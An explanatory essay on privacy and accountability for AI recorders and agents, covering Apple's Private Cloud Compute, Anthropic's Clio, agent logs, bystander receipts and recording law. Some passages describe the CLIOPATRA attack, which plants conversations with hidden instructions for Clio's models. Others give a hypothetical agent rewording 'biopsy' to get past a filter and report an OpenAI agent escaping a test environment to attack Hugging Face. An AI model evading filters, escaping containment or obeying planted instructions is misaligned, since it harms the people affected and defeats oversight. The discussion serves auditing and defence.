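The experiment used neither Apple's servers nor its research environment, so it isn't evidence that Apple keeps photographs. The result was also nearly inevitable, because the researchers approved the dishonest program themselves and nobody inspected it. On the real system, an outsider might notice code that stores 48 kilobytes per picture. The chance of that depends on how many skilled people look and how readable the programs are, and the experiment didn't measure either. Husain and Nguyen recommend explicit rules against learning from the data, tight limits on storage and outgoing connections, and independent tests of what the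 software does. The limits seem especially useful, because checking whether data can get out is easier than searching a large program for every possible misuse.

Apple's control over the system is another weakness. *PCC* (2024), written by the security firm Trail of Bits when Apple announced the design, points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also signs the server software, publishes the log and writes the phone software that checks the log. The system can make it hard for Apple to cheat without leaving public evidence, but can't make cheating impossible.

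Attestation doesn't show that the software works well, either. After a reporter's trial, IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) warned that Siri Recap can misread private chats, and even flawless attestation wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

### Attackers in the building

Researchers with physical access to computers have broken secure enclaves, the isolated parts of a chip that hold its keys. Someone who extracts a signing key can sign a false measurement of a server's software, and a phone would then trust the server no matter what software it runs.

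To guard against tampering, Apple photographs a server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an observer from outside the company monitors the checks when it reaches the data centre. These steps make large-scale tampering expensive. Spreading requests across many servers limits the damage if somebody still tampers with one.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on NVIDIA and Intel chips in Google's data centres instead of Apple's own. Apple still approves all the software and keeps its own tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. The attestation for any component that could leak user data has to rest on hardware from at least two independent companies, so breaking one company's chip shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Its page about the watch features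 doesn't specify whose data centres handle recaps.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand that bound Google but not Apple. If the protections work, Google has no readable requests to hand over. But Google controls the buildings, so a government that could compel its help might gain the physical access needed to attack the system.

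### Keeping less to begin with

A provider can avoid many of these problems by never receiving the data. Live Rewind, for example, normally transcribes speech without a server. An outsider can partly test a claim like this by disconnecting the devices from the internet. If the feature still works, it doesn't need a server, though the devices could upload data once they reconnect.

Processing on the device mainly protects the device's owner, as with Recall. It does not help a friend who worries about what the owner will do with her words.

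Deleting audio at capture protects the people recorded, since nobody can leak a recording that no longer exists. A small buffer also gives some physical assurance, because a chip with room for 15 seconds of sound can't hold a day of it. But text needs far less space. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, 15 seconds of sound takes up 480 kilobytes. An hour of steady talk at 150 words a minute is about 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of plain text. The same buffer could therefore hold almost nine hours of transcript, so limiting its size does little to stop a device from keeping a record of what people said.

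InfoQ also cites a practitioner on Reddit who divides cloud services into three kinds. Some providers can see and keep everything, some promise to retain nothing, and some use attested hardware that is supposed to prevent their own staff from seeing the data. Customers of the second kind have to trust the company to keep its promise.

### Clio

Providers often want to know what people use their systems for, which they can't learn if they keep nothing. Anthropic keeps conversations but shows its analysts only summaries of large groups of them. The summaries come from a tool called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations" (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

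Clio first has an AI model describe each conversation, for example by its topic, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private information, and a final model removes any summary in which it finds private details. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help planning lessons, but would not see any teacher's conversation.

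To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. In a separate privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group summary contained private information. Since each group combines many conversations, the audit covered far fewer than 5,000 summaries. The researchers do not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. They say such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

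In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn the diagnosis by planting conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for Clio's models. If Clio needs 50 conversations to form a group, the attacker plants 49, so Clio keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it. The group's summary can then reveal the diagnosis. Under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, the attack extracted the medical history from 65% of the target conversations, and it was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

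That figure assumes that the target's conversation is in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attack would succeed about once in 1,500 attempts at best, and the attacker would have to plant around 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample.

The dispute has become more pressing since Anthropic opened the tool to outsiders. Anthropic renamed the tool from Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to its *Clio* (2024) page. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the grouped results, which Anthropic also published.

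Before publication, specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from those results, without success. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, but not to any person. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes planted conversations as possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates in advance and a person reviews every summary. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know a good deal about a study beforehand. Anthropic is probably right about strangers attacking the studies it has run so far. But the Imperial team worked from finished results and couldn't plant conversations, so its audit is no evidence that such an attack would fail.

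The privacy protections also make Clio's mistakes harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that nobody can read the original conversations to catch the error. In a hypothetical example from its guidance, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations.

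Clio restricts what analysts and the public learn from conversations, but it leaves the conversations themselves on Anthropic's servers. It therefore doesn't address the concerns of people who object to the provider keeping their words at all.

### Showing that something is gone

A company can prove that it has a file by producing it, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it doesn't have one. Even if it shows an inspector an empty disk, there may be another disk, a backup or a copy that an employee took home.

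Encryption reduces what a provider has to prove. If the provider stores everything in encrypted form and destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless, wherever it is. Private Cloud Compute does this to its data volumes at each reboot. The provider still has to show that nobody copied the short key, or the readable data, before it destroyed the key. Dittmar and colleagues write that cryptographic protocols alone can't make a server delete a request, so the software has to do it.

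The better evidence is established before the data arrives. If inspectors have confirmed that a program cannot store a request or send it elsewhere, and attestation shows that this program was running, there is good reason to believe that no copy left it. A provider that kept ordinary backups for years can't create the same evidence afterwards.

The inspectors would also have to look for more than exact copies, because Husain and Nguyen's dishonest server could have deleted every photograph on time and still kept the numbers needed to rebuild them. A company may also change how it wants to use data. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, starting with iOS 27, Apple asks users to opt in to letting it train AI on their data. This doesn't necessarily affect recaps, but it shows why "not stored" and "not used for training" should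 be separate promises, each with its own check.

### The person across the table

In the café, all this evidence would have gone to Cox. His phone was supposed to check the servers before sending them the barista's words, but the barista would have had no part in that check. Apple's list of protections for people nearby includes no check that those people can run themselves.

Cox could have shown the barista his phone's record of the servers it had used. At best, the barista would have learned that Apple's servers were running approved software, but not whether Cox meant to save the summary or copy it into another app. Attestation can raise the probability that the provider keeps its promise, but the trust test also depends on the user.

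A check for bystanders could work much like the one for servers. The watch would broadcast a signed statement giving its software version, whether Siri Recap was on and how long it kept summaries. The barista's phone would verify the signature, look up the version in a public log and display something like "Summarising speech, keeps text for seven days". The statement would have to include the settings, because the software has the same hash whether the feature is on or off. It would also need a changing credential, or shops could use the broadcasts to track the wearer.

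Manufacturers would have to agree on a common standard, as they would for the tags in BLINDSPOT. Until most of them did, people whose phones received no statement couldn't tell whether there was no recorder nearby or one that didn't follow the standard. And a wearer who wanted to deceive people could record the conversation on another device while their watch truthfully broadcast that it was off.

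## Records of what the agent itself did, and who may read them

A watch could broadcast its settings to people nearby, but that wouldn't show them what an agent does with their words the following week. Suppose Tom's agent had sent the team update itself and mentioned Priya's biopsy. Priya would have learned very little from a notice in the planning meeting that the agent was taking notes. She would want to know what the agent sent, to whom, and whether anybody had approved it. The place to look is the agent's activity log, which records what the agent did, as distinct from what it recorded about people.

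### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three ways for outsiders to see what agents are doing. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's messages or requests. It may show only that some AI agent was involved, or it may point to a particular agent and to a card listing its tools, its permissions and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring software checks actions as they happen and can flag or block them. It doesn't require a stored history, but it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on sending certain data. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs so that people can investigate afterwards.

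If the team update had carried an identifier, its readers would have known that an agent sent it. Monitoring might have stopped the email before it went out, and a log would have let somebody reconstruct what happened.

Monitoring and logs are already common in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both scan conversations for policy violations, and developers log agents' actions to find bugs. Identifiers are much rarer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven had published stable identifiers and internet addresses that let websites recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which makes it harder for another program to impersonate it. The index relies on what companies had published by the end of 2025, so it may miss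 undocumented practices and later changes. But in August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure.

If the form used to send the false murder tip in Philadelphia had carried a label identifying Claude as the sender, the police could have known who sent it the same day, instead of more than eleven weeks later.

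### What an audit needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives five conditions a log must meet before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's conduct. The table applies them to the team update.

| Condition | What the log must provide |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The message and its recipients, as well as the fact that the agent sent an email |
| Lifecycle coverage | Earlier attempts, including any version that a filter blocked |
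| Policy checkability | Whether a rule required approval, and whether anyone gave it |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from Tom's request through the agent to the email software |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against someone changing the log afterwards |

Many logs meet the first condition and fail the third. Imagine that Tom's employer lets agents email a fact about a person's health only with that person's approval. The log shows that at 10:42 the agent sent an email to the whole team, and it includes the full text. This entry is consistent with at least three histories:

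1. The rule applied, and Priya approved the email.
2. The rule applied, and nobody asked her.
3. The employer introduced the rule a week later, so the agent didn't need approval.

The agent broke the rule only in the second history, and the log can't tell an auditor which one is true. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule, which are "comply", "violate" and "undecidable", the last written ⊥. If π is the rule, L is the log, and a field that π depends on is missing from every relevant entry, then

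π(L) = ⊥

The log needs two extra fields for each email, rather than more emails in the same format. One field should record whether the rule required approval, and the other should record who gave it. If nobody did, the second field should contain the word "nobody", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to record an approval.

An auditor's verdict can also depend on whether the record covers the whole lifecycle of an action. For example, a filter may have blocked the agent's first draft, and the agent may then have replaced "biopsy" with "medical procedure" and got Tom's approval for the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email and the approval would miss the agent's attempt to get round the filter.

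Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of logs from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can change entries without detection. At level 1, the system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, a hash chain links the entries. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

Even a level 3 log can be false, because whoever runs the agent could leave the email out before signing the log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the recipient of an agent's action should attest to it instead. In Tom's case, the email service could sign a receipt for the email, and the service would have less reason than Tom to hide it.

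It is hard to say how far current agents fall short. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the AI model without checking it. An attacker who can exploit such a tool may also be able to corrupt its records, which is a bad sign. But the scan counted security weaknesses rather than failed audits, and several of the projects are research software, so the results are weak evidence about the agents in people's watches and offices.

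Keeping good logs need not slow an agent much. Software called Aegis checks each action before the agent carries it out and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In reported tests, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 actions, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Its records usually identified the program that acted, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

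Making up for a missing log later is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote what. When every agent's name was removed, the method identified the right agent 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Even perfect identification would not show whether anyone had approved the email.

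They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This goes slightly too far, since Tom's employer could hold him responsible for everything his agent sends, whatever the log shows. But without a log, the employer might punish Tom for a software fault and leave it unfixed.

### Tracing an unknown agent to its owner

An agent's log is no use to people who don't know whose agent it is. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. OpenAI separately noticed that something had gone wrong in its test. The two companies worked out what had happened only when their investigations connected.

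Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make that connection deliberately. Most capable agents send what they read to a model on a company's servers, and the company logs it under a customer's account. The method works as follows:

1. Someone reports a harmful agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised body puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply to the agent's message.
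3. It notes when the agent read the signal, and sends the signal and a narrow time window to the model companies.
4. Each company searches its own logs for that window and lists the sessions and accounts that match.
5. The company reviews the list. It can then warn or suspend a customer, or disclose the customer's identity if the law requires it.

The authorised body never sees the other customers' sessions. If the owner isn't trying to hide, a unique code works very well. In the researchers' tests, the search found every code they placed in a conversation, but codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software condensed the page before the model saw it.

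An owner who wants to hide can have other software rewrite everything before the model reads it, which removes any exact code. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and way of framing a request. The company reports any session that contains enough of them. The following results are for five planted features, with three or four needed for a match, depending on the setting.

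| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even the small error rates in the last column can produce many false matches. If 10,000 innocent conversations were active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches alongside the one real match. A stricter setting, with nine features planted and six required, cut the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. When the owner knew the list of possible features and rewrote the input accordingly, detection at the five-feature setting fell to 19.2% for conversations but stayed at 93.9% for web pages. A match on features is therefore a reason to investigate an account, but it would be reckless to treat it as proof.

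The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware. It also depends on the model company to search honestly and to keep logs that link conversations to accounts. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep no such logs, so the feature that best protects the barista's words from Apple's staff would also prevent this kind of search.

A government could use the same search to find people who have done nothing harmful. It could plant a code on a web page it disapproves of and ask companies which customers' agents had read the page. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised parties, record each request and review it before acting. Those safeguards are sensible, but they would not help much in a country where the government decides who is authorised.

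### Who reads the record

Suppose Tom's agent keeps an excellent log and everybody knows the agent is his. Priya still can't read the log. Tom can, but he is one of the people whose conduct is in question.

The political scientist Mark Bovens holds that accountability needs a forum, meaning a person or body with the power to question an actor, judge its conduct and require a correction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies this account to AI agents. A log may be evidence for a forum, but it can't replace the forum. In Tom's office, the forum might be a privacy officer who can make him send a correction.

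Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, to see how much a reader could learn about each stage of an action. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described its activity records. Only six made clear when someone could stop a consequential action, four described an independent check on the agent's work, and two explained how to repair any damage. One explained how a person could challenge an action, but it was about contestable AI design in general rather than a working agent.

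These counts don't show how many companies have a complaints process. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail and had one person code them, and there is little reason for a paper about a new programming agent to mention customer service. It may be more telling that 30 of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user, yet rarely described any way for those people to respond.

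Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record. The user would see the important steps and what can still be changed. An auditor would see which rules and permissions applied, where the agent could have been stopped, and who overrode a check. An affected third party would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, who is responsible, and how to get it corrected. All the views would include the same action number, so if Priya's view listed her as having approved the email, an auditor could look up the number and find that she hadn't.

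### A receipt for a bystander

The third party's view could be a receipt. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, requires a receipt for an agent's action to include the tool and its inputs, the person and agent involved, the rule that applied, any approval, the outcome, and a signature that others can verify offline. Much of this would be useless to Priya, and some of it, such as the rest of Tom's email, might be none of her business. A bystander's receipt could be shorter, as in these invented examples.

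| Entry | Priya | The barista |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Emailed a fact about your health to your team | Summarised speech near you for 35 minutes |
| Authority claimed | Tom's request; your approval required, but nobody asked you | Wearer's setting for all-day summaries |
| What still exists | The sent email and a note in the agent's memory | A text summary, due to expire in seven days |
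| Who is responsible | Tom and his employer | The wearer, whom the provider can contact |
| How to object | Write to the privacy officer, quoting the action number | Send the provider the code on this receipt |
| Who signed it | The email service | The watch |

Priya's receipt is fairly easy to deliver, because the agent's message names her and her employer has her address. The barista's is harder, because a watch that identified him to notify him would collect more information about him than Siri Recap does now. It could instead send a receipt with a random code to every phone nearby. Anyone with the code could object later without giving a name.

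The code should let the barista ask for deletion but not read the summary, which might contain what other customers had said. Otherwise, a customer sitting nearby could use a receipt to read about the barista's drunken outing. The woman whose family's city came up in conversation would get no receipt if she wasn't in the café.

### When the log is another recording

The most obvious objection to detailed logs is that they contain the information they are supposed to protect. A log that shows exactly what Tom's agent sent has to include the biopsy. Even if Priya persuades Tom to delete it from the agent's memory, it stays in the log, and it is harder to remove if the log is well protected against tampering. Chan and colleagues add that as agents take over more of people's activities, a record of what the agents did becomes a record of their users' lives, which governments and companies could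 abuse.

Encryption can solve part of this problem. The software can encrypt the text of each email with a separate key and store it outside the log, while the log keeps a hash of the encrypted text. If the employer later destroys the key, nobody can read about the biopsy, but the hash chain remains intact and still shows that the agent sent something to the team at 10:42. A hash of the unencrypted text would be less safe, because someone could hash a few likely sentences about Priya and see which one matched.

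The records also need limits on access. Chan and colleagues suggest that some readers should get only totals, others should get records without names, and anyone who wants to identify a person should have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Shi and DiFranzo would keep records of different kinds of action for different lengths of time, and preserve the relevant ones when a dispute begins.

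Privacy and accountability conflict most directly over how long logs are kept. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none to show the Philadelphia police by the time it told them about the false tip, while one that kept everything for years would hold a large archive about people who never had a complaint. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of actions that reach outsiders, such as emails and purchases, for longer than records of private searches and drafts.

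### Can openness damage trust?

In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. People given many claims and supposed facts still have to work out which to believe. A provider could publish all its logs without helping the barista judge whether to trust it.

A receipt partly answers O'Neill, because it is short and its reader may be able to check it. Priya can ask a colleague whether the email arrived. She needs someone else, such as an auditor, to check the parts she can't. Suppose the auditor compares 100 randomly chosen receipts with the underlying logs. If the provider had falsified 5% of its receipts, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one false receipt (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). If it had falsified 1%, the chance would be about 63%. This check would not reveal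 actions for which the provider never issued a receipt.

O'Neill also warned that people who know everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", for instance by writing bland references. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen thinks people who have to justify themselves to outsiders may even stop doing the right things if they can't easily explain them. He gives the example of Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads. Donors found the measure easy to understand, and charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff and administration until they worked less well.

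A similar rating for recorders could easily go wrong. If reviewers scored products by how few seconds of audio they stored, a device that deleted the audio immediately but kept the transcripts forever would get a perfect score.

Nguyen is mostly concerned with experts who must explain their reasons to the general public. A receipt is less intrusive because it reports an action to one affected person and doesn't require Tom to defend his reasons. It should probably leave out the agent's reasons too. The agent's explanation would be more text from the same model and could be written to please the reader, whereas the email service can confirm a list of recipients.

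Even so, receipts could change how people behave. If Priya got one every time Tom mentioned her to his agent, he might hesitate to ask it how to support her while she waits for biopsy results. Nguyen accepts that some surveillance is necessary, and thinks it is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and those watching them are careful and well-intentioned. By that standard, there is a much stronger case for opening a large provider's records to expert auditors than for opening a private user's conversations to everyone they mention.

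Feng and colleagues propose a compromise of this kind, which they call protective visibility. They based it on interviews with people who had built AI companions. One woman had given her agent an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, but stepped in when the agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. The researchers conclude that users needn't see everything an agent writes about itself. But users should always be able to inspect and correct any record about them, including the agent's guesses and whatever remains after a request to forget. They should also always be able to inspect and correct any action that affects people outside the relationship, such as a public post, a purchase or a message to someone else.

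The second part matters because the letters the first woman chose not to read went to real people. But Feng and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they wrote it to protect users, so Tom could inspect the email about Priya but she could not.

The natural extension is to let people inspect records about themselves in other people's agents, as laws on access to personal data already do in some situations. Without exceptions, Priya could read whatever Tom had confided to his agent about working with her, and few people think they have a right to read a friend's diary. One solution is to keep such notes private until the agent acts on them, for example by sending them to someone or using them to assess her work, and then give her a receipt. This would suit friends and colleagues reasonably well, but it would give less protection to an employee whose manager has a year of summaries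 about her, because the manager can use them without the agent doing anything further.

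## What the law requires recorders to tell people

A café's location largely determines whether anyone has to tell a barista about a summary of his conversation. Suppose a customer, Lena, wears a watch like Cox's, which stores no audio. The watch summarises her chat with the barista at the counter and then, while she sits typing, his conversations with other customers. She tells nobody. The café could be in Louisiana, where one participant's consent is usually enough, in California, where everyone may have to agree, or in the European Union.

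### Louisiana

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets people intercept a conversation if one party to it consents (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Louisiana law also works this way in many cases (WBRZ, *Smart glasses could be restricted with proposed law*). Lena can therefore consent to recording her own chat without telling the barista. Under the federal Act, her consent would not count if she recorded the chat to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, such as blackmail.

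The lack of audio doesn't exempt the watch from the Wiretap Act. The Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Those contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which is nearly all that a summary contains.

This matters for the barista's talk with the other customers, because Lena is not part of it and none of the speakers has consented. She could argue that people talking across a café counter can't expect privacy, since the Act protects spoken words only when the speaker justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting them. That argument would be much weaker for a therapy session behind a closed door. She could also say that she meant to capture only her own conversations, since the Act covers only intentional interception, but that is harder to believe once she has read a summary of strangers' holiday plans and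 left the feature on. The provider could also be liable if a court found that it had acquired the strangers' words itself, and Lena's consent wouldn't protect it.

The final text of Louisiana's smart glasses rule, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026), forbids a participant in a direct conversation from using recording glasses to "video and record or transcribe" it without telling the other participants. An early version would have required everyone's consent, according to Route Fifty's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026), but legislators changed it to require only notification.

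The law doesn't cover Lena's watch because it isn't eyewear. If she switched to glasses, she might have to tell the barista that she was recording their chat. But the law wouldn't protect the other customers, because it exempts background capture in public places and people who record conversations they aren't part of. It leaves those recordings to the state's older surveillance law. It also lets people make audio recordings or transcripts of their own conversations at their workplace, so the barista could transcribe Lena with his own glasses without telling her. More sensibly, it exempts recordings that preserve evidence of a crime, which would protect someone in Erik Crespo's position.

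Suing under the new law would be difficult. A claimant has to show actual damages from unlawful "videoing and recording and dissemination". The official summary, the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 965 (HB 410)* (2026), has "recording or dissemination" instead. If courts follow the law's own wording, a person who was recorded may have no claim unless the recording was shared.

### California

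Eleven US states require everyone's consent to a recording, and The Next Web describes secret recording in those states as a potential felony. In California, it is a crime to intentionally eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026). An injured person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater.

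A communication is not confidential if the people talking may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. Lena's chat across the counter is probably not confidential, while a therapy session at home almost certainly would be. As recorders become more common, people will have more reason to expect them, so the law could protect fewer conversations under this definition.

It is unsettled whether a summary of a confidential conversation counts as a recording. *Watch what you say* (Whittaker, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that lawyers see a conflict between Apple's listening features and the law in several states. Privacy Forum's *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature* argues that describing the watch as "processing" speech may not avoid all-party consent laws. According to CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), California's rule covers using an "electronic amplifying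 or recording device" either to eavesdrop or to record. It would be hard to accuse Lena of eavesdropping on her own conversation, so a claim about that would probably depend on whether turning speech into text is recording. If she captured other people's confidential talk, they could accuse her of eavesdropping, and the lack of audio would help her less.

*New Apple Watches have ears* calls it unfair that a watch owner might have to defend a transcription that Apple had encouraged, and suggests that Apple should cover its customers' legal costs. But so far, the main lawsuits over AI note-takers have targeted the companies that make them.

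### The note-taker lawsuits

In these cases, the companies present their products as tools that the customer uses, like a tape recorder. The people suing say the company is an outsider listening for its own benefit.

The best-known suit began in August 2025 against Otter.ai, whose note-taker joins video calls. The original complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, alleges that Otter recorded people who had no Otter account and used their conversations to train its AI models without telling them. Otter leaves it to account holders to get everyone else's permission, according to Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026). Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

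MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to go ahead under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy law and Illinois's law on biometric data. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so nobody has yet proved that Otter did what the complaint describes.

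The federal claims are difficult to make because federal law generally allows recording with one party's consent, and Otter's account holders consented. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that the plaintiffs rely on the exception for interception that furthers a crime or civil wrong. The complaint against Granola similarly argues that the company's alleged breaches of California law and other laws cancel its customer's consent. If courts accept this argument, one party's consent will give note-taker companies little protection from federal claims in states that require everyone's consent.

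| Company sued | Allegation | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Recorded non-users on video calls and trained AI on their words | Main claims may proceed (August 2026) |
| Granola | Captured calls invisibly through the user's device, and used anonymised data to improve its models by default on some plans | None reported by late October 2026 |
| SoundHound | Its voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant and kept the caller's details to improve its AI | None reported by late October 2026 |
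| ConverseNow | Its AI assistant intercepted a call to Domino's | Case may proceed (August 2025) |
| RingCentral and Heartland Dental | Their AI tool analysed patients' phone calls | Federal claim dismissed (January 2026), then amended |
| Google | Gemini analysed private emails, chats and calls by default | Dismissed for lack of standing (July 2026), then amended |

Some courts ask whether a company is capable of using what it hears for its own purposes. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) covers the ConverseNow decision, and Holland & Knight (2026) describe a similar ruling against the call-analysis company Invoca, in which the court accepted allegations that Invoca could use the data for itself and did. In the dental case, an Illinois court instead treated the AI analysis as a core part of RingCentral's service. The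 analysis therefore fell within an exception for the ordinary course of business, according to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026).

If more courts adopt the capability test, a provider whose servers can't keep or reuse speech will have a better claim to be a mere tool. Apple, for example, could cite Private Cloud Compute. But these cases concern phone calls, online meetings and email, and none of them settles how the law treats a watch that summarises people talking in a room and then deletes the audio.

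### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, whether it's in a sound file or a text summary. The controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data, doesn't always need consent and can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest instead. But the controller normally still has to tell the people concerned about the processing.

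When personal data is collected directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires that they be told at the time who the controller is, why the data is being collected, how long it will be kept and what rights they have. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. It ruled that filming passengers was collecting data directly from them, so the transport company could not delay telling them. By the same logic, if the GDPR applies to Lena, she should tell the barista about her watch before it summarises him.

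Article 14 covers information about a person that comes from a source other than that person, such as what a customer says about a girlfriend's family. The controller must usually tell the person within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A controller with only a remark about a city to help find the person would probably be excused.

The GDPR might not apply to Lena, since it exempts individuals engaged in "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man whose house had been attacked put up a camera that also filmed the public footpath, and the court held that he was not exempt. In 2018 it refused the exemption to Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about people they visited door to door, although the notes were only a memory aid. The 2018 ruling suggests that a recap is not exempt just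 because it resembles jotted notes. Lena's private summary of her own chat may still be exempt, but an all-day record of strangers in a café seems closer to Ryneš's filming of the footpath.

When the exemption applies, it covers only Lena. The GDPR still applies to the company that supplies the means of processing, though the company's exact duties depend on how much control it has.

The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a controller whether it holds data about them and get a copy, along with the source and recipients, usually within a month. But a bystander can end up with nobody to ask. If Lena is exempt, she doesn't have to answer the barista. The provider may be unable to read her encrypted summaries or tell whose words they contain, and the GDPR doesn't require a controller to identify people just to answer their requests. Priya would have someone to ask if Tom's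 agent worked for his employer in the EU. She could request what the employer held about her biopsy, though not a copy that would violate other people's rights.

Consent is also least convincing at work. Social Europe argues that one participant can't give valid consent for a whole meeting, and that an employee's consent is doubtful because the employer has much more power. Meetings also often touch on health or union matters, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Someone harmed by a breach can claim compensation even if they lost no money.

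### Telling people they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their AI systems so that anyone interacting directly with one learns that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and deepfakes. Anyone who uses a system to recognise people's emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, must inform the people exposed to it.

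Lena's watch doesn't talk to the barista, so the duty to disclose that it's an AI probably doesn't apply. If she used it to infer his mood from his voice, she might have to tell him, unless her use was purely personal.

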